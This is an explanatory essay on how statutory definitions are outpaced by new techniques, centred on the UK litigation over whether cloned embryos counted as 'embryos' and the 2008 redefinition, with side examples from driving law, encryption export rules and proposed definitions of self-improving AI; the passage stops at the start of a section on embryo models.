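# When new techniques outrun legal definitions: cloning, embryo research, cryptography and AI self-improvement

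## How a legal definition can be overtaken

In 2001 British law defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". By then biologists had a technique, proven on sheep, for making an embryo without fertilisation, and lawyers disagreed over whether the law applied to such embryos.

Legislatures often define what they want to regulate by the technique they know, and then somebody finds another technique. This has happened with cloned embryos, with embryo-like structures grown from stem cells, and with encryption software, whose export the United States has long restricted. In 2025 and 2026, legislators drafted bills that define superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than people) or self-improving AI systems, although the techniques that might lead to either are still changing.

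A statutory definition is the clause in an act that fixes what a word means for the purposes of that act. The act's duties and penalties depend on it. If an act requires a licence for research on embryos, for example, the definition of "embryo" determines which laboratories need one. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, distinguishes the term that sets a law's scope ("this regulation applies to AI") from the definition of that term ("AI means..."). He argues that legislators should use a term to set a law's scope only if they can define it well enough.

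The first person to interpret a legal definition is usually someone who is about to act, or their lawyer. An official, such as a licensing agency or a constable, then applies it, and judges have the final say on what it means. In August 2017 a police officer in Ruislip saw a driver, Ramsey Barreto, hold his phone up to the car window for 10 to 15 seconds to film the scene of an accident. Magistrates convicted him of using a hand-held phone while driving, but the Crown Court quashed the conviction and prosecutors appealed to the High Court. The regulation, which dated from 2003, covered holding a phone during a call or some "other interactive communication function", such as sending a message or going online. In *DPP v Barreto* (2019), the High Court sided with Barreto because filming through a car window did not involve communicating with anyone.

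A court can read a statute literally, giving the words their ordinary meaning and accepting the consequences. It can also read the statute purposively, asking what the legislature was trying to achieve and adopting a less natural meaning if the natural one would defeat that aim.

In the embryo dispute the government had counted on the second approach. Hansard's report of the Lords debate of 26 November 2001 has a health minister, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, explaining that counsel had advised that courts would look to the purpose of the act. Purposive reading has a limit, though. Emily Jackson, a legal scholar and member of the British embryo regulator, wrote for the Progress Educational Trust that judges may not ask what Parliament would have intended had it foreseen the new technique, since they would then be making law. (The Law Lords, then the country's highest court, did eventually bring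 cloned embryos within the act, as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in its *Fifth Report*, notes.)

Old words in a law can often cover new things easily. English lawyers have a presumption to this effect, that a statute is "always speaking". The judges in Barreto's case readily treated a smartphone as a "mobile phone", although in 2003 very few phones had a camera or an internet connection. But they would not extend the list of things a driver must not do with the phone.

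### Three kinds of definition

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, imagines a rule that every vehicle on sale must have ABS, the system that stops wheels from locking. This is a technique-based definition, because it specifies how something is made or done. An inspector can quickly check whether a vehicle complies, but a manufacturer who invents a better brake that works on a different principle breaks the rule by using it instead.

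A result-based definition describes what a thing is, can do or can become, however it came about. Under the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person commits an offence by driving while "unfit to drive through drink or drugs". If a chemist synthesises a new drug next year, the offence will cover it without amendment. Much of the criminal law works like this, which is why most inventions cause lawyers no trouble. Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing is murder whether it is done with bare hands or a newly designed device. The drawback is that somebody has to judge, case by case and usually after the event, whether a driver was unfit.

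Legislators can avoid that argument by setting a measured threshold, a number that stands in for the property that matters. In the 1996 text of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, the limit was 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, which a laboratory can measure, and a minister could change the figure by regulation. *Drink driving law*, a guide from the AA, a motoring organisation, warns drivers that they can be unfit even below the limit. British law deals with this by keeping separate offences for driving while unfit and driving over the limit.

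Blood alcohol makes a fairly durable legal threshold because its effect on driving depends on the human body, which changes very slowly. How well an encryption key of a given length protects a message depends on computers, and so does what an AI model can do after a given amount of training computation. Both can change within a few years.

There is no sharp line between the three kinds, as Bennett Moses shows by rewriting her brake rule in steps. Instead of requiring ABS, the rule could require a vehicle to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a road under a given depth of water. Any type of brake could then qualify, but a car with mediocre brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits would fail despite being safe. The rule could instead require only that the car cause no harmful collision with a stationary object that comes into view at a set distance. That would cover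 the bouncing car but not a flying one. The most general version is that "all must act so as to preserve human life". No invention could make that rule outdated, but it would give a car designer no guidance. Each step makes the rule last longer but harder to apply. Bennett Moses concludes that wording alone cannot guarantee fair treatment of technologies nobody has thought of yet.

Schuett finds much the same trade-off in AI law. He sorts definitions by how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. He writes that it is easy to establish whether a system uses a particular technique, but highly uncertain whether today's techniques will still be in use later. Definitions by capability seem more durable to him, and many can also be precise, such as whether a machine can move objects around. But he doubts that a legislature could define general intelligence at or above the human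 level without hopeless vagueness, and that is the capability that matters most to people worried about very advanced AI. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes simply to replace definitions by technique with definitions by capability.

### Missing too much, catching too much

A definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out something it should cover given its purpose, and over-inclusive if it covers something it should leave out. One definition can be both. Bennett Moses uses the stock legal example of a ban on vehicles in a park, and supposes that the ban is meant to spare visitors noise and fumes. It would keep out a silent, clean, harmless "bubble car", but might let in a noisy "hover car" that flies over the grass without driving on it.

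A legal definition of a technology can be too narrow or too broad. In 1992 the United States passed the Audio Home Recording Act to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant copying onto digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet and, as Bennett Moses notes, the act has brought in no money for most of it. The European Commission's 2021 draft of its AI law had the opposite problem. It defined an AI system partly as software developed with techniques listed in an annex. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this was too broad, since there is no agreed line between AI and statistics or signal processing. Schuett was less concerned, because a second annex, which listed high-risk uses, did most to narrow the law's scope.

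Whether a definition has failed in either way depends on its purpose, and people can disagree about the purpose. The government changed the phone rule on 25 March 2022, nearly two years and eight months after the Barreto judgment. Its announcement, *Transport Secretary declares zero tolerance for phone use behind the wheel* (2022), described the old wording as a loophole dating from before phones could take videos. But the High Court had thought the narrow reading "coincides with and reflects the purpose of the legislation", because in 2003 the worry was drivers making calls and sending texts. The old definition missed nothing if the purpose was to stop calls and texts, but it missed a great deal if the purpose was to keep drivers' eyes on the road.

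The officials who planned the phone rule had tried to avoid tying it to particular devices. In a June 2003 letter quoted in the judgment, the transport department proposed "to prohibit the type of activity rather than to try and define different devices". This was sensible, but it still went wrong because people began using phones for new activities. The gap did less harm than it might have because a broader result-based rule still applied. The court pointed out that filming at the wheel could be strong evidence of careless or even dangerous driving.

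Some laws fit badly because they were vague from the start, not because a new technique overtook them. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart observed that in a rule banning vehicles from a park, the word "vehicle" has a clear core (a working car) and a doubtful fringe (roller skates, a toy car). Anyone could have foreseen the question about roller skates when the rule was made, and a more careful drafter could have listed them. Bennett Moses contrasts this with the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's view that no wording can rule out every future doubt, because something nobody had imagined may appear. Her example is the word "mother". Before in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the woman who supplied the egg and the woman who gave birth were always the same person, so a law giving custody to the mother was clear on this point. IVF made the law ambiguous even though its drafters had not been careless.

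Other laws fail because people deliberately design around them. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole, for example, arranges the client's affairs to fall outside the law's wording. Railways and IVF, as Bennett Moses says, were developed for reasons unrelated to avoiding the law, and so was the cloning of sheep. This distinction can blur over time. People may later adopt an innocently invented technique because the law does not cover it, and if the law sets a numerical threshold, they know exactly how far they can go without being covered.

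### Embryos, keys and models

In ordinary fertilisation, a sperm enters an egg, the half-set of chromosomes from each comes together, and about a day later the cell divides into two. Because this process takes hours, a legislature that wants to regulate embryos has to pick a moment in it. The British act of 1990 treated fertilisation as complete only when "a two cell zygote" appeared.

Cell nuclear replacement (CNR), also called somatic cell nuclear transfer, creates an embryo without sperm. A biologist removes an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all the cell's DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell. A pulse of electricity or a chemical then makes the egg divide much as a fertilised one would. The embryo is a clone because it has almost exactly the same genes as whoever supplied the body cell. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep this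 way in 1996. Jackson writes that in 1990 people had not thought this possible.

The 1990 act banned one form of cloning, in which the new nucleus is put into an embryo. Cell nuclear replacement (CNR) puts it into an egg instead, so strictly speaking the ban did not cover it, as the Progress Educational Trust's *never mind the law on cloning* explains. Parliament has since rewritten the main definition of an embryo, and the amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* also covers an egg undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo".

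Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many possibilities an attacker might have to try. Each extra bit doubles that number. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Key length is therefore an understandable choice for a legislator who wants a simple measure of encryption strength.

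However, the measure depends on the type of encryption. In symmetric encryption, the sender and the receiver share one secret key. In asymmetric encryption, the receiver has a public key that anybody may use to scramble a message and a private key that unscrambles it. The two keys are mathematically related, and an attacker can exploit that relationship instead of trying every key. With RSA, a widely used asymmetric method, that means finding the prime factors of a very large number. Asymmetric keys therefore have to be much longer. By the usual estimate, a 3,072-bit RSA key is about as hard to break as a 128-bit symmetric one. These comparisons assume the best attack known at the time, so a key of the same length protects less if someone finds a better attack.

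An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. To train a language model, a computer has it predict the next fragment of a word in a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this trillions of times. Developers usually follow this with further training, in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted according to its score on each attempt.

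Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for the main stage is six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments would thus need

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That figure measures the computation used to train the model. It does not include the computation used when people run the model, and it does not directly measure what the model can do.

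"AI improving AI" can mean several things. A chess program can improve by playing against itself, without human lessons. A developer may use one model to write the code, create the training exercises or run the experiments for the next, while people choose the direction. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. The speed of this loop would depend on how much of the work the systems take over and on limits that greater intelligence may not ease much, such as the supply of chips and the time experiments take.

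Schuett proposed a legal definition of self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance", to replace the vaguer idea of general intelligence. This short, result-based definition is too broad because, read literally, it covers the chess program. It may also be too narrow, because it could exclude a model that builds a more capable successor without altering itself, unless a court counts the successor as the same agent.

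## The British litigation over cloned embryos, 2001 to 2003

The British definition of an embryo goes back to the early years of IVF. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what scientists and doctors should be allowed to do with human embryos. In 1984 the committee reported that an embryo should have "a special status", but not that of a living child or an adult. Parliament based the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 on that report (Pattinson and Kind, 2017, *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*). The act made it an offence to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to decide who got a licence.

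Under section 1(1), "embryo" meant "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and references to an embryo included "an egg in the process of fertilisation". The definition is partly circular, since it uses "embryo" to define "embryo". This circularity later helped the government a good deal, though it looks like clumsy drafting.

Section 3(3) listed activities that the HFEA could never license. Paragraph (d) prohibited "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus taken from a person, another embryo, or a later stage of an embryo's development. The drafters were trying to forbid cloning, but they assumed it would start with an embryo, whereas CNR starts with an unfertilised egg.

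For some years ministers did not think this left a gap in the law. In a 1998 written answer in Hansard, Lord Sainsbury of Turville said that the act expressly prohibited nuclear replacement in a cell of an embryo, and that other kinds of cloning could not happen because the HFEA had decided not to license them. He was assuming that the procedure at issue needed a licence, which it did only if its product was an "embryo" under section 1(1). The Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, made the same assumption in his 2000 report on stem cell research.

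### The research regulations and the lawsuit

The 1990 act allowed embryo research for five purposes, covering matters such as infertility, contraception and congenital disease. A UK Parliament briefing describes these purposes as concerned with the creation and development of embryos. In January 2001 Parliament approved regulations that added three more: learning about the development of embryos, learning about serious disease, and using that knowledge to develop treatments. Hansard's record of the Lords debate gives Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease, cancer and diabetes as examples.

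Cloning was part of the reason for the change. Embryonic stem cells can become any of the 200 or so types of cell in the body, and a patient's immune system might not reject stem cells taken from an embryo cloned from that patient. The Science and Technology Committee therefore described the new regulations as allowing "therapeutic cloning", which means creating cloned embryos for research and treatment rather than for pregnancy.

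Ministers could do this without a new act because Parliament had expected the list of research purposes to grow and in 1990 had given them the power to extend it. They had no power to change the definition of an embryo, so the regulations on embryo research would not apply to a CNR embryo if it fell outside section 1(1).

Bruno Quintavalle, director of the ProLife Alliance, which opposed cloning and research that destroys embryos, took this point to court. Lord Alton, who opposed the regulations, recalled that Lord Rawlinson, a former Law Officer (one of the government's chief legal advisers), had already warned ministers that their approach was open to challenge. The High Court first dealt with the case on 26 January 2001 and, according to Hansard, postponed deciding whether it could go ahead until a full hearing on or after 15 June.

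The alliance had an unusual aim. It wanted a declaration that the law did not regulate cloned embryos at all, because it hoped, as Pattinson and Kind put it, that Parliament would then have to act and would choose a blanket ban. Its main argument was short:

- The act regulates embryos, and an embryo is something "where fertilisation is complete".
- Fertilisation means the joining of a sperm and an egg, and CNR uses no sperm.
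- So a CNR embryo is not an embryo for the purposes of the act, and the HFEA has no say over it.

It also argued, as a fallback, that if a CNR embryo did count as an embryo, section 3(3)(d) prohibited replacing the egg's nucleus, so the HFEA could never license the procedure. Either argument, if successful, would have prevented the government from carrying out its plan to permit cloning research under licence.

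### The High Court ruling and the emergency act

On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane accepted the Pro-Life Alliance's main argument. The act's definition of an embryo required fertilisation, and CNR involved none, so its product was not an embryo within the act. The government's lawyers had asked him to read the words about fertilisation as applying only to embryos created by fertilisation. He thought this would rewrite the definition, but he said so with some reluctance because he could see what his ruling would leave unregulated. He rejected the Alliance's fallback argument about section 3(3)(d).

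For the moment, anybody in England could make a cloned human embryo without a licence and try to start a pregnancy with it. Quintavalle told The Independent (*Cloning of babies can go ahead, court rules*) that "the law as it stands is hopeless" and that the HFEA had no power to stop this.

The government appealed and also introduced a bill. The Lords debated it on 26 November, and the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. Its one substantive section made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation".

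This section exempts only fertilisation, so it covers CNR without naming it, along with any method scientists might invent later. That makes it durable, although it does not match cloning exactly. If a laboratory induced an unfertilised egg to develop without a nucleus from anyone else, the embryo would not be a copy of an existing person in the way that Dolly was a copy of another sheep, but the act would still forbid placing it in a womb. Splitting an early embryo, by contrast, produces genetically identical twins, yet the law could well treat both halves as created by fertilisation and therefore outside the ban.

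The 2001 act also used the word "embryo" without defining it. Parliament evidently assumed that readers would recognise an embryo however it was created, and the Law Lords later reached a similar conclusion about the 1990 act.

One peer complained in the Lords, according to Hansard, that the bill would prohibit placing a cloned embryo in a woman but not making one. He said it could take nine or twelve months to settle the law if the government's appeal went to the House of Lords. Ministers accepted this gap in the bill because they wanted the HFEA to license the making of cloned embryos, and for that they needed to win the appeal.

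### The Court of Appeal

The Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 16 January 2002 and allowed it two days later (ICLR, *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, 2002). All three judges agreed that the 1990 act covered CNR embryos.

Lord Phillips, who presided in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, accepted that this reading was somewhat forced. The court was willing to adopt a "strained" construction if it was "viable", meaning that it did not stretch the language to breaking point, and "plainly necessary" to give effect to Parliament's intention. It found that intention in the act as a whole, which, for ethical reasons, strictly controlled the creation and use of embryos. It then read a few extra words into section 1(1), so that "embryo" meant a live human embryo where, *if it is produced by fertilisation*, fertilisation is complete.

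That insertion brought CNR embryos within the act, but other parts of the act were still written as if every embryo came from a sperm and an egg. Lord Phillips acknowledged three resulting gaps. Pattinson and Kind describe the two most important.

One gap concerned the time limit for keeping an embryo. The act prohibited keeping an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, the first visible sign of the body's axis, and treated the streak as having appeared no later than 14 days after the gametes (the sperm and egg) were mixed. CNR does not involve mixing gametes, so the 14-day period had no starting point. The other gap concerned consent. The act required written consent from people whose gametes were used to create an embryo, but not from a person who supplied a body cell for cloning, because a body cell is not a gamete.

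Mr Ozimic, spokesman for SPUC, the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, responded to this by saying that anyone who gave a blood sample could apparently be cloned without knowing it, and the clone grown in a laboratory "for many weeks or months". He was right about the wording but overstated the danger, because once the act applied, making a cloned embryo without a licence was a crime. Lord Phillips also pointed out that the HFEA could write the missing requirements into any licence it granted. But two of the act's most important protections now depended on the regulator's choices rather than on the statute.

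The court ordered the alliance to pay costs estimated at £100,000 and refused it permission to appeal, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law*. Quintavalle said he would petition the House of Lords directly, because the judges had "usurped the functions of Parliament".

### The Lords' argument

Five Law Lords heard the appeal in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* on 19 and 20 February 2003 and dismissed it on 13 March. Lord Bingham gave the main speech.

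He started from the principle that a court must give effect to Parliament's purpose, within the permissible bounds of interpretation. It should therefore read a disputed provision in the context of the whole act, and the act in the context of the situation that led Parliament to pass it. He warned that if judges read every provision literally, drafters would feel obliged to provide for every contingency, which would make statutes enormously complicated. Judges might also concentrate so hard on the details that they defeated Parliament's purpose.

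Lord Bingham next considered the purpose of the act. IVF had made it possible to create human embryos outside the body, and Parliament had responded by forbidding a few practices and requiring a licence for others. He did not think Parliament had left anything in this field unregulated.

The third step dealt with applying a statute to later developments. Under the "always speaking" rule, courts apply a statute to present-day conditions, but they also hold that its words keep the meaning they had when Parliament used them. Lord Bingham saw no conflict between the two, and gave the example of an old act about dogs. A court could never apply the act to cats. It could apply it to an animal that people now regard as a dog, even if they did not when Parliament passed the act, because the word can cover more animals without changing its meaning. Similarly, a judge in 1974 had held that a tape recording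 was a "document" under court rules, since one of the main functions of a document is to give information.

Lord Steyn added that courts should presume an act to be always speaking unless it is one of the exceptional acts that Parliament aimed at a particular problem of its day. English judges had long read statutes this way. In *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* (1880), which the Court of Appeal had relied on, the judges held that the Post Office's monopoly over telegraphs, granted in 1869, extended to the telephone. Parliament had made that easy by defining a telegraph to include "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications" by electric signals.

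To decide whether CNR embryos were a new kind of dog or a cat, Lord Bingham used a test from *Royal College of Nursing v DHSS* (1981). The Abortion Act 1967 protected abortions carried out by a registered doctor. By the 1970s hospitals were using a drug that induced labour over many hours, with nurses doing much of the work, and the question was whether the doctor was still the one terminating the pregnancy. Lord Wilberforce set out how a court should approach a development that Parliament had not known about:

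- The court may apply the act if the new facts are of the same kind as those Parliament had in mind, or if the act has a clear purpose that would fail without the extension.
- It should be slower to do so if Parliament meant the act to be narrow, and much slower if the new thing differs "in kind or dimension" from what the act was about.
- It must never fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had known.

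The test that later brought cloned embryos within the law came from a dissent in which Lord Wilberforce argued for reading the 1967 act narrowly. He thought the nurses' role went beyond what the act allowed, but he was outvoted three to two.

For CNR, however, the test supported regulation. Lord Bingham said that embryos made by CNR and by fertilisation are very similar organisms. The main difference is that a CNR embryo, if it develops, will become a clone of the person who supplied the nucleus. He considered this a reason for more regulation.

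Lord Bingham still had to interpret the words "where fertilisation is complete". "Where" can mean "provided that" or "once". The alliance took the first meaning and argued that every embryo had to meet this condition, but Lord Bingham took the second. He reasoned that the act's drafters had been thinking about fertilised eggs and had wanted to specify when such an egg became an embryo, so the phrase did not restrict the kinds of embryo that the act protected. On this reading the court did not need to add any words to the act. Lord Millett reached the same result through the circularity in the definition. He said the drafters had assumed that everyone knew what an embryo was and had then required only that it be live and human, which are requirements about what an embryo is rather than how it was made.

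The Lords found a result-based definition ("a live human embryo") inside what looked like a technique-based one. They could do this only because the definition used the word "embryo" to define an embryo. If the drafters had avoided this circularity by defining an embryo as the product of a human sperm and a human egg, Lord Bingham's reading probably could not have worked.

### Why the cloning ban did not apply

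The Lords read section 3(3)(d) differently. It prohibited replacing a nucleus "of a cell of an embryo". In CNR the scientist removes the nucleus from an egg, and according to Lord Bingham there is no embryo until the new nucleus is in place. The ban therefore did not apply, and the HFEA could license the technique. It granted the first licence for such research in August 2004.

The Lords read the definition according to its purpose but the ban literally, which can look inconsistent. Pattinson and Kind defend the result better than the Lords did. To extend the ban to CNR, a court would have to know that its purpose was to stop all cloning, but the only evidence for that purpose is the ban itself, which mentions one method. If the court looks instead to the act's general concern for the status of embryos, the narrow reading makes sense, because replacing an embryo's nucleus destroys an existing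 embryo and CNR does not.

They also found that the courts had the biology slightly wrong. The judges believed that a scientist takes the nucleus out of a body cell and puts it into the egg, but the team that made Dolly fused a whole body cell with the emptied egg, as later cloning laboratories have done. Section 3(3)(d) refers to replacement with "a nucleus taken from a cell", so the government could also have argued that fusing a whole cell fell outside the section. Nobody made that argument in court, but sixth-formers did when Pattinson and Kind had them argue a version of the case before a mock Supreme Court.

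### Whether the judges rewrote the act

Those sixth-formers, 16- and 17-year-olds from four state schools in north-east England, had not studied law and did not know the case was real. Their five "justices" split four to one on the definition. The dissenter reasoned that Parliament had not foreseen the technique, so the act could not cover it. Pattinson and Kind note that most academic commentators on the real case agreed with her. Morgan and Ford (2004), in *Cell phoney*, accepted that if CNR lay outside the act, making and using cloned embryos would be unregulated and Parliament might have to legislate.

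The critics' case is serious. Parliament had defined "embryo", and judges declined to apply the definition as it stood. The statute creates crimes, and English courts usually read such statutes narrowly so that people can know in advance what is forbidden. A scientist who made a cloned embryo in December 2001 could have pointed to a High Court ruling that no licence was necessary. Six weeks later, the Court of Appeal read the statute as having required one all along. Parliament had also responded quickly, passing the emergency act in under three weeks.

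Lord Bingham's reading of "where fertilisation is complete" has a weakness too. Section 1(1) also covers an egg still "in the process of fertilisation". If the act protects the egg from the start of that process, the moment of completion decides little, and it is odd that the drafters put it at the centre of their definition merely to fix a time. The analogy with dogs and cats does not settle the matter either. A CNR embryo is like a new kind of dog if the relevant category is "human embryo" and like a cat if it is "fertilised human embryo", and the parties disagreed about which category applied.

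Lord Wilberforce had warned against asking what Parliament would have done. Lord Phillips came close to ignoring this warning, if the Progress Educational Trust quoted him correctly, when he said that Parliament would "certainly" have included cloning in the act had it known of the technique. Lord Bingham was more careful. He asked only whether Parliament could rationally have intended to leave live human embryos made by CNR unregulated, had it known that they were possible, and he thought it could not have.

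Parliament might have done many things about cloning in 1990, and a judge who picks one of them is making law. It takes much less guesswork to conclude that Parliament would not have carefully licensed research on fertilised embryos while allowing anyone to do anything with cloned ones. Lord Bingham was surely right on that narrow point, and even the alliance did not claim that anybody in 1990 had wanted cloning to be unregulated.

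But his question does not settle whether cloned embryos should be licensed or banned. *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, a piece opposing the ruling published by the Progress Educational Trust, argued that section 3(3)(d) proved that Parliament had known about cloning, disliked it and intended to forbid it. The argument has some force. In the mid-1980s the embryologist Steen Willadsen cloned sheep by fusing cells from early embryos with eggs whose nuclei he had removed. Although nobody in 1990 expected this to work with a cell from an adult, a well-informed drafter could have extended the ban to eggs, so the omission was partly a mistake and not only bad luck. The Lords' ruling may therefore have permitted something that the Parliament of 1990 would have banned.

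Yvette Cooper, then a health minister, answered that Parliament had "clearly intended" in its 2001 debates that the HFEA should regulate CNR research. That is a fair political point, because elected members had voted for the research regulations only months earlier. It is weaker as a legal argument, because what members assumed in 2001 cannot change what the 1990 Act meant.

Judges who favour the purposive approach tend to reply that the critics have too simple an idea of legislative intention. Lord Sales (2019), a Supreme Court judge, said in a speech that when courts refer to what the legislature intended, they mean what it "would reasonably have intended" if it had concentrated on the situation that later arose. In another speech, Lord Sales (2024) argued that people exaggerate the conflict between natural meaning and purpose, because nobody can understand language without some idea of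 what the speaker is using it for. This is persuasive about language in general, but his account of intention has courts ask something very close to the question Lord Wilberforce told them not to ask. It also leaves judges to decide what would have been reasonable.

On balance, the Lords' decision seems defensible as a reading of section 1(1), because the words "live human embryo" could bear the meaning the Lords gave them and the other reading produced a result that nobody had wanted. But the Lords did have a choice, and a careful High Court judge had refused to read the section their way. Parliament replaced the definition in 2008.

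### Where the method stops

Twenty years later, a tax dispute limited how far a statute's purpose can extend its wording. British law charges value added tax at a zero rate on "newspapers", under a provision that in substance dates from 1973. News Corp, the publisher of *The Times* and *The Sun*, disputed the tax on digital editions sold between 2010 and 2016, arguing that they were newspapers too. It relied on the always-speaking rule. Digital readers got much the same journalism as print readers, it argued, so if the zero rate exists to help people read the news, it makes little difference whether they read it on paper.

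A tribunal agreed with the company, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected its argument in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC* (2023). The judges accepted that statutes are generally always speaking. However, the zero rate had survived only because European Union law let the United Kingdom keep the tax exemptions it already had on 1 January 1991. That law also prohibited widening the exemptions and required courts to read them strictly. Newspapers in 1991 were printed on paper, so including digital editions would have widened the exemption. By the time of the judgment, Parliament had already extended the zero rate to electronic publications from May 2020.

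Digital newspapers arguably resemble printed ones as closely as CNR embryos resemble fertilised ones. The cases came out differently because the 1990 act's purpose would have failed without the extension, whereas an external rule prevented the tax exemption from being expanded. This fits Lord Wilberforce's warning that courts should be slow to extend an act that Parliament meant to be narrow. Drafters who rely on judges to keep a definition up to date therefore need to consider what sort of act it is in. Courts are more likely to extend a definition in a scheme that regulates a whole field than one in an exemption or a short list of prohibited acts, such as the things drivers must not do with a phone.

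A country's approach to legal interpretation also matters. Lord Sales (2025) contrasted the British approach with that of the United States, where courts began to move from purposive interpretation towards textualism in the 1980s, influenced by the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and others. Textualism holds that courts should interpret a legal text by its plain and ordinary meaning alone, without regard to legislative intent. A textualist judge could still have adopted Lord Millett's argument, which rests on the words "live human embryo", but would have found it much harder to accept Lord Phillips's extra words about embryos "produced by fertilisation".

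## The British redefinition of 2008 and embryo models grown from stem cells

The Law Lords' ruling of March 2003 brought cloned embryos within the 1990 act, but the act still described an embryo in terms of fertilisation. The regulator's chief executive, Maureen Dalziel, had already said in July 2002 that "new, clearer legislation is desperately needed", according to *The HFEA and the current regulatory framework*, a chapter of the Select Committee on Science and Technology's 2007 report.

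The government promised a review in January 2004. It began a public consultation the following year, as Pincock reported in *UK consults on embryo law*, and one of its many questions was how the law should define an embryo for research. A new act received royal assent on 13 November 2008, and its definition came into force on 1 October 2009, almost eight years after the High Court found the gap. The delay did little harm, because the higher courts' reading of the old definition applied for most of that time.

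### The new section 1

Section 1(1)(a) of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, as amended by the 2008 act, defines "embryo" as "a live human embryo", apart from certain embryos that are partly animal. Parliament deleted the words "where fertilisation is complete" but kept the circularity that had saved the old definition in court. The official commentary on the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* (2008) explains that the law should apply to all live human embryos "regardless of the manner of their creation". This result-based definition is in substance the one Lord Millett had found in the old text.

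Section 1(1)(b) also covers an egg that is in the process of fertilisation or "undergoing any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". This phrase covers CNR, and it would cover an unfertilised egg chemically induced to develop. The process can be of any kind, but it has to happen to an egg. That requirement probably seemed safe in 2008, since fertilisation and cloning both start with an egg.

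Parliament also repealed the emergency cloning act of 2001 and the old ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus. Instead, section 3 forbids anyone to place in a woman an embryo other than a "permitted embryo". Broadly, that means an embryo created when sperm from a man's testes fertilises an egg from a woman's ovaries, with no alteration to the DNA. This is a sensible use of a technique-based definition, because a new technique is illegal until somebody makes the case for it. If the law listed forbidden techniques instead, a new one would be legal until somebody noticed it.

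Section 1(6) allows the health secretary to make regulations that extend "embryo", "eggs", "sperm" or "gametes" to things those words would otherwise exclude, if this appears "necessary or desirable" in the light of developments in science or medicine. Ministers had no such power in 2001.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of any regulations made under this power. The minister can add to the definition but cannot remove anything from it. Under section 1(7), the minister also cannot add anything that contains non-human DNA, whether from the nucleus or the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own.

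### Embryos that are partly animal

The special treatment of animal DNA goes back to a dispute that began while ministers were preparing the new act. In November 2006 researchers at King's College London and Newcastle University applied to the HFEA for licences to carry out CNR with human body cells and animal eggs. A professor at King's told the select committee that his team had no access to human eggs and could not start work without animal ones. The resulting embryos would have only human nuclear DNA, but their mitochondria would come from the animal.

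After the Quintavalle litigation over whether a cloned embryo was an "embryo", the HFEA had to decide whether a hybrid was "human". The Select Committee on Science and Technology describes the two tests the HFEA used. The first was whether the hybrid contained a full human genome. The scientists the HFEA consulted thought it did, since mitochondrial DNA contributes very little to an embryo's development. The second was viability. The HFEA would treat a hybrid with a full human genome as a live human embryo unless someone clearly proved that it could never be viable.

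The act does not mention viability. The HFEA seems to have taken the idea from a sentence in which Lord Millett described a human embryo as having "the normal potential to develop" into a foetus and eventually a human being. The committee objected that this test was circular, because the only way to find out whether a hybrid could develop was to place it in a woman, which was a crime. If a hybrid failed the test, nobody would regulate it. The committee also mentioned experiments in which scientists had genetically altered early embryos so that they could not implant, and asked whether those would still count as embryos.

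In January 2007 the HFEA concluded that hybrids were probably within its remit, but it postponed the two applications until it had consulted the public. The committee agreed but criticised the delay, because a public consultation could not settle what a statute meant. It also pointed out that scientists had said early in 2006 that they might want to create such embryos, so the HFEA could have consulted then. Both the HFEA and the committee wanted Parliament to decide the general question.

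Parliament did so by creating a new category, the "human admixed embryo", in section 4A of the amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. Four of the definition's five paragraphs describe particular methods, such as putting human genetic material into an animal egg, combining human and animal gametes, or adding animal cells to a human embryo. The fifth covers any other embryo containing both human and animal DNA "in which the animal DNA is not predominant". The drafters separately covered replacing an animal egg's nucleus with a human nucleus and replacing it with a whole human cell, a distinction absent from the old cloning ban.

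Researchers need a licence to create or keep an admixed embryo, may not keep it beyond 14 days, and may not place it in a woman or an animal. A minister can amend the five paragraphs by regulation but cannot repeal them. Because these embryos have their own category, strict rules apply to them without anyone having to decide whether they are human. But the category also creates a new boundary, and someone may one day have to decide when animal DNA becomes predominant.

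### How biologists make an embryo model

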